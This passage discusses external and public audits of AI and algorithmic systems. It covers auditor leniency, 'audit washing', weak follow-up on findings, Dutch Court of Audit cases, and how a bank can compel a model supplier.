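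The client may also choose an auditor who is likely to be lenient. An auditor from civil society told Ojewale and colleagues that companies usually let in people "willing to say nice things" about the technology. Ojewale and colleagues use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a questionable practice look legitimate. For example, a supplier could advertise an audit of its model's accuracy when the real objection is that nobody should use such a model to judge people's trustworthiness.

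Schiff and colleagues conclude that most external audits of AI do not yet meet the usual criteria for independence, knowledge of the client's internal controls and open reporting. They see this as a stage in a young profession's development and note that auditors have already improved some clients' models and records. Their interviews took place over a few months of a single year, so they cannot show whether the profession will mature.

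Many of the auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed had no specific measure of success, and some had never thought about how to define one. They wrote almost all their reports for readers inside the client's organisation. One suggested writing an internal version first and then editing it for the public, partly as a "sweetener for regulators". Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 65% of practitioners said that audited organisations did not commit to fixing problems within a set time.

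Public audit offices are in a better position, because they choose what to examine and report to parliament. After the 2022 audit of nine algorithms, the responsible Dutch minister said she would work with the organisations on the shortcomings. In February 2025, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations told parliament that the Court of Audit was examining three algorithms that year, as in previous years. Publicity may matter more than the finding. The Dutch probation service stopped using OxRec only when inspectors published faults the service had known about for seven months, although this single case does not prove that publication made the difference.

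One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that the design of an audit should include "the consequences and penalties". Inside the bank, the audit department can assign each repair to a person with a deadline and report overdue repairs to the board. A supplier is harder to compel. If it ignores a finding, the bank may be able to claim damages under the contract or stop using the model, but stopping has drawbacks. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more work to do by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. A bank that wants its supplier to take an audit seriously therefore needs to have another way to assess loans ready before a dispute begins.
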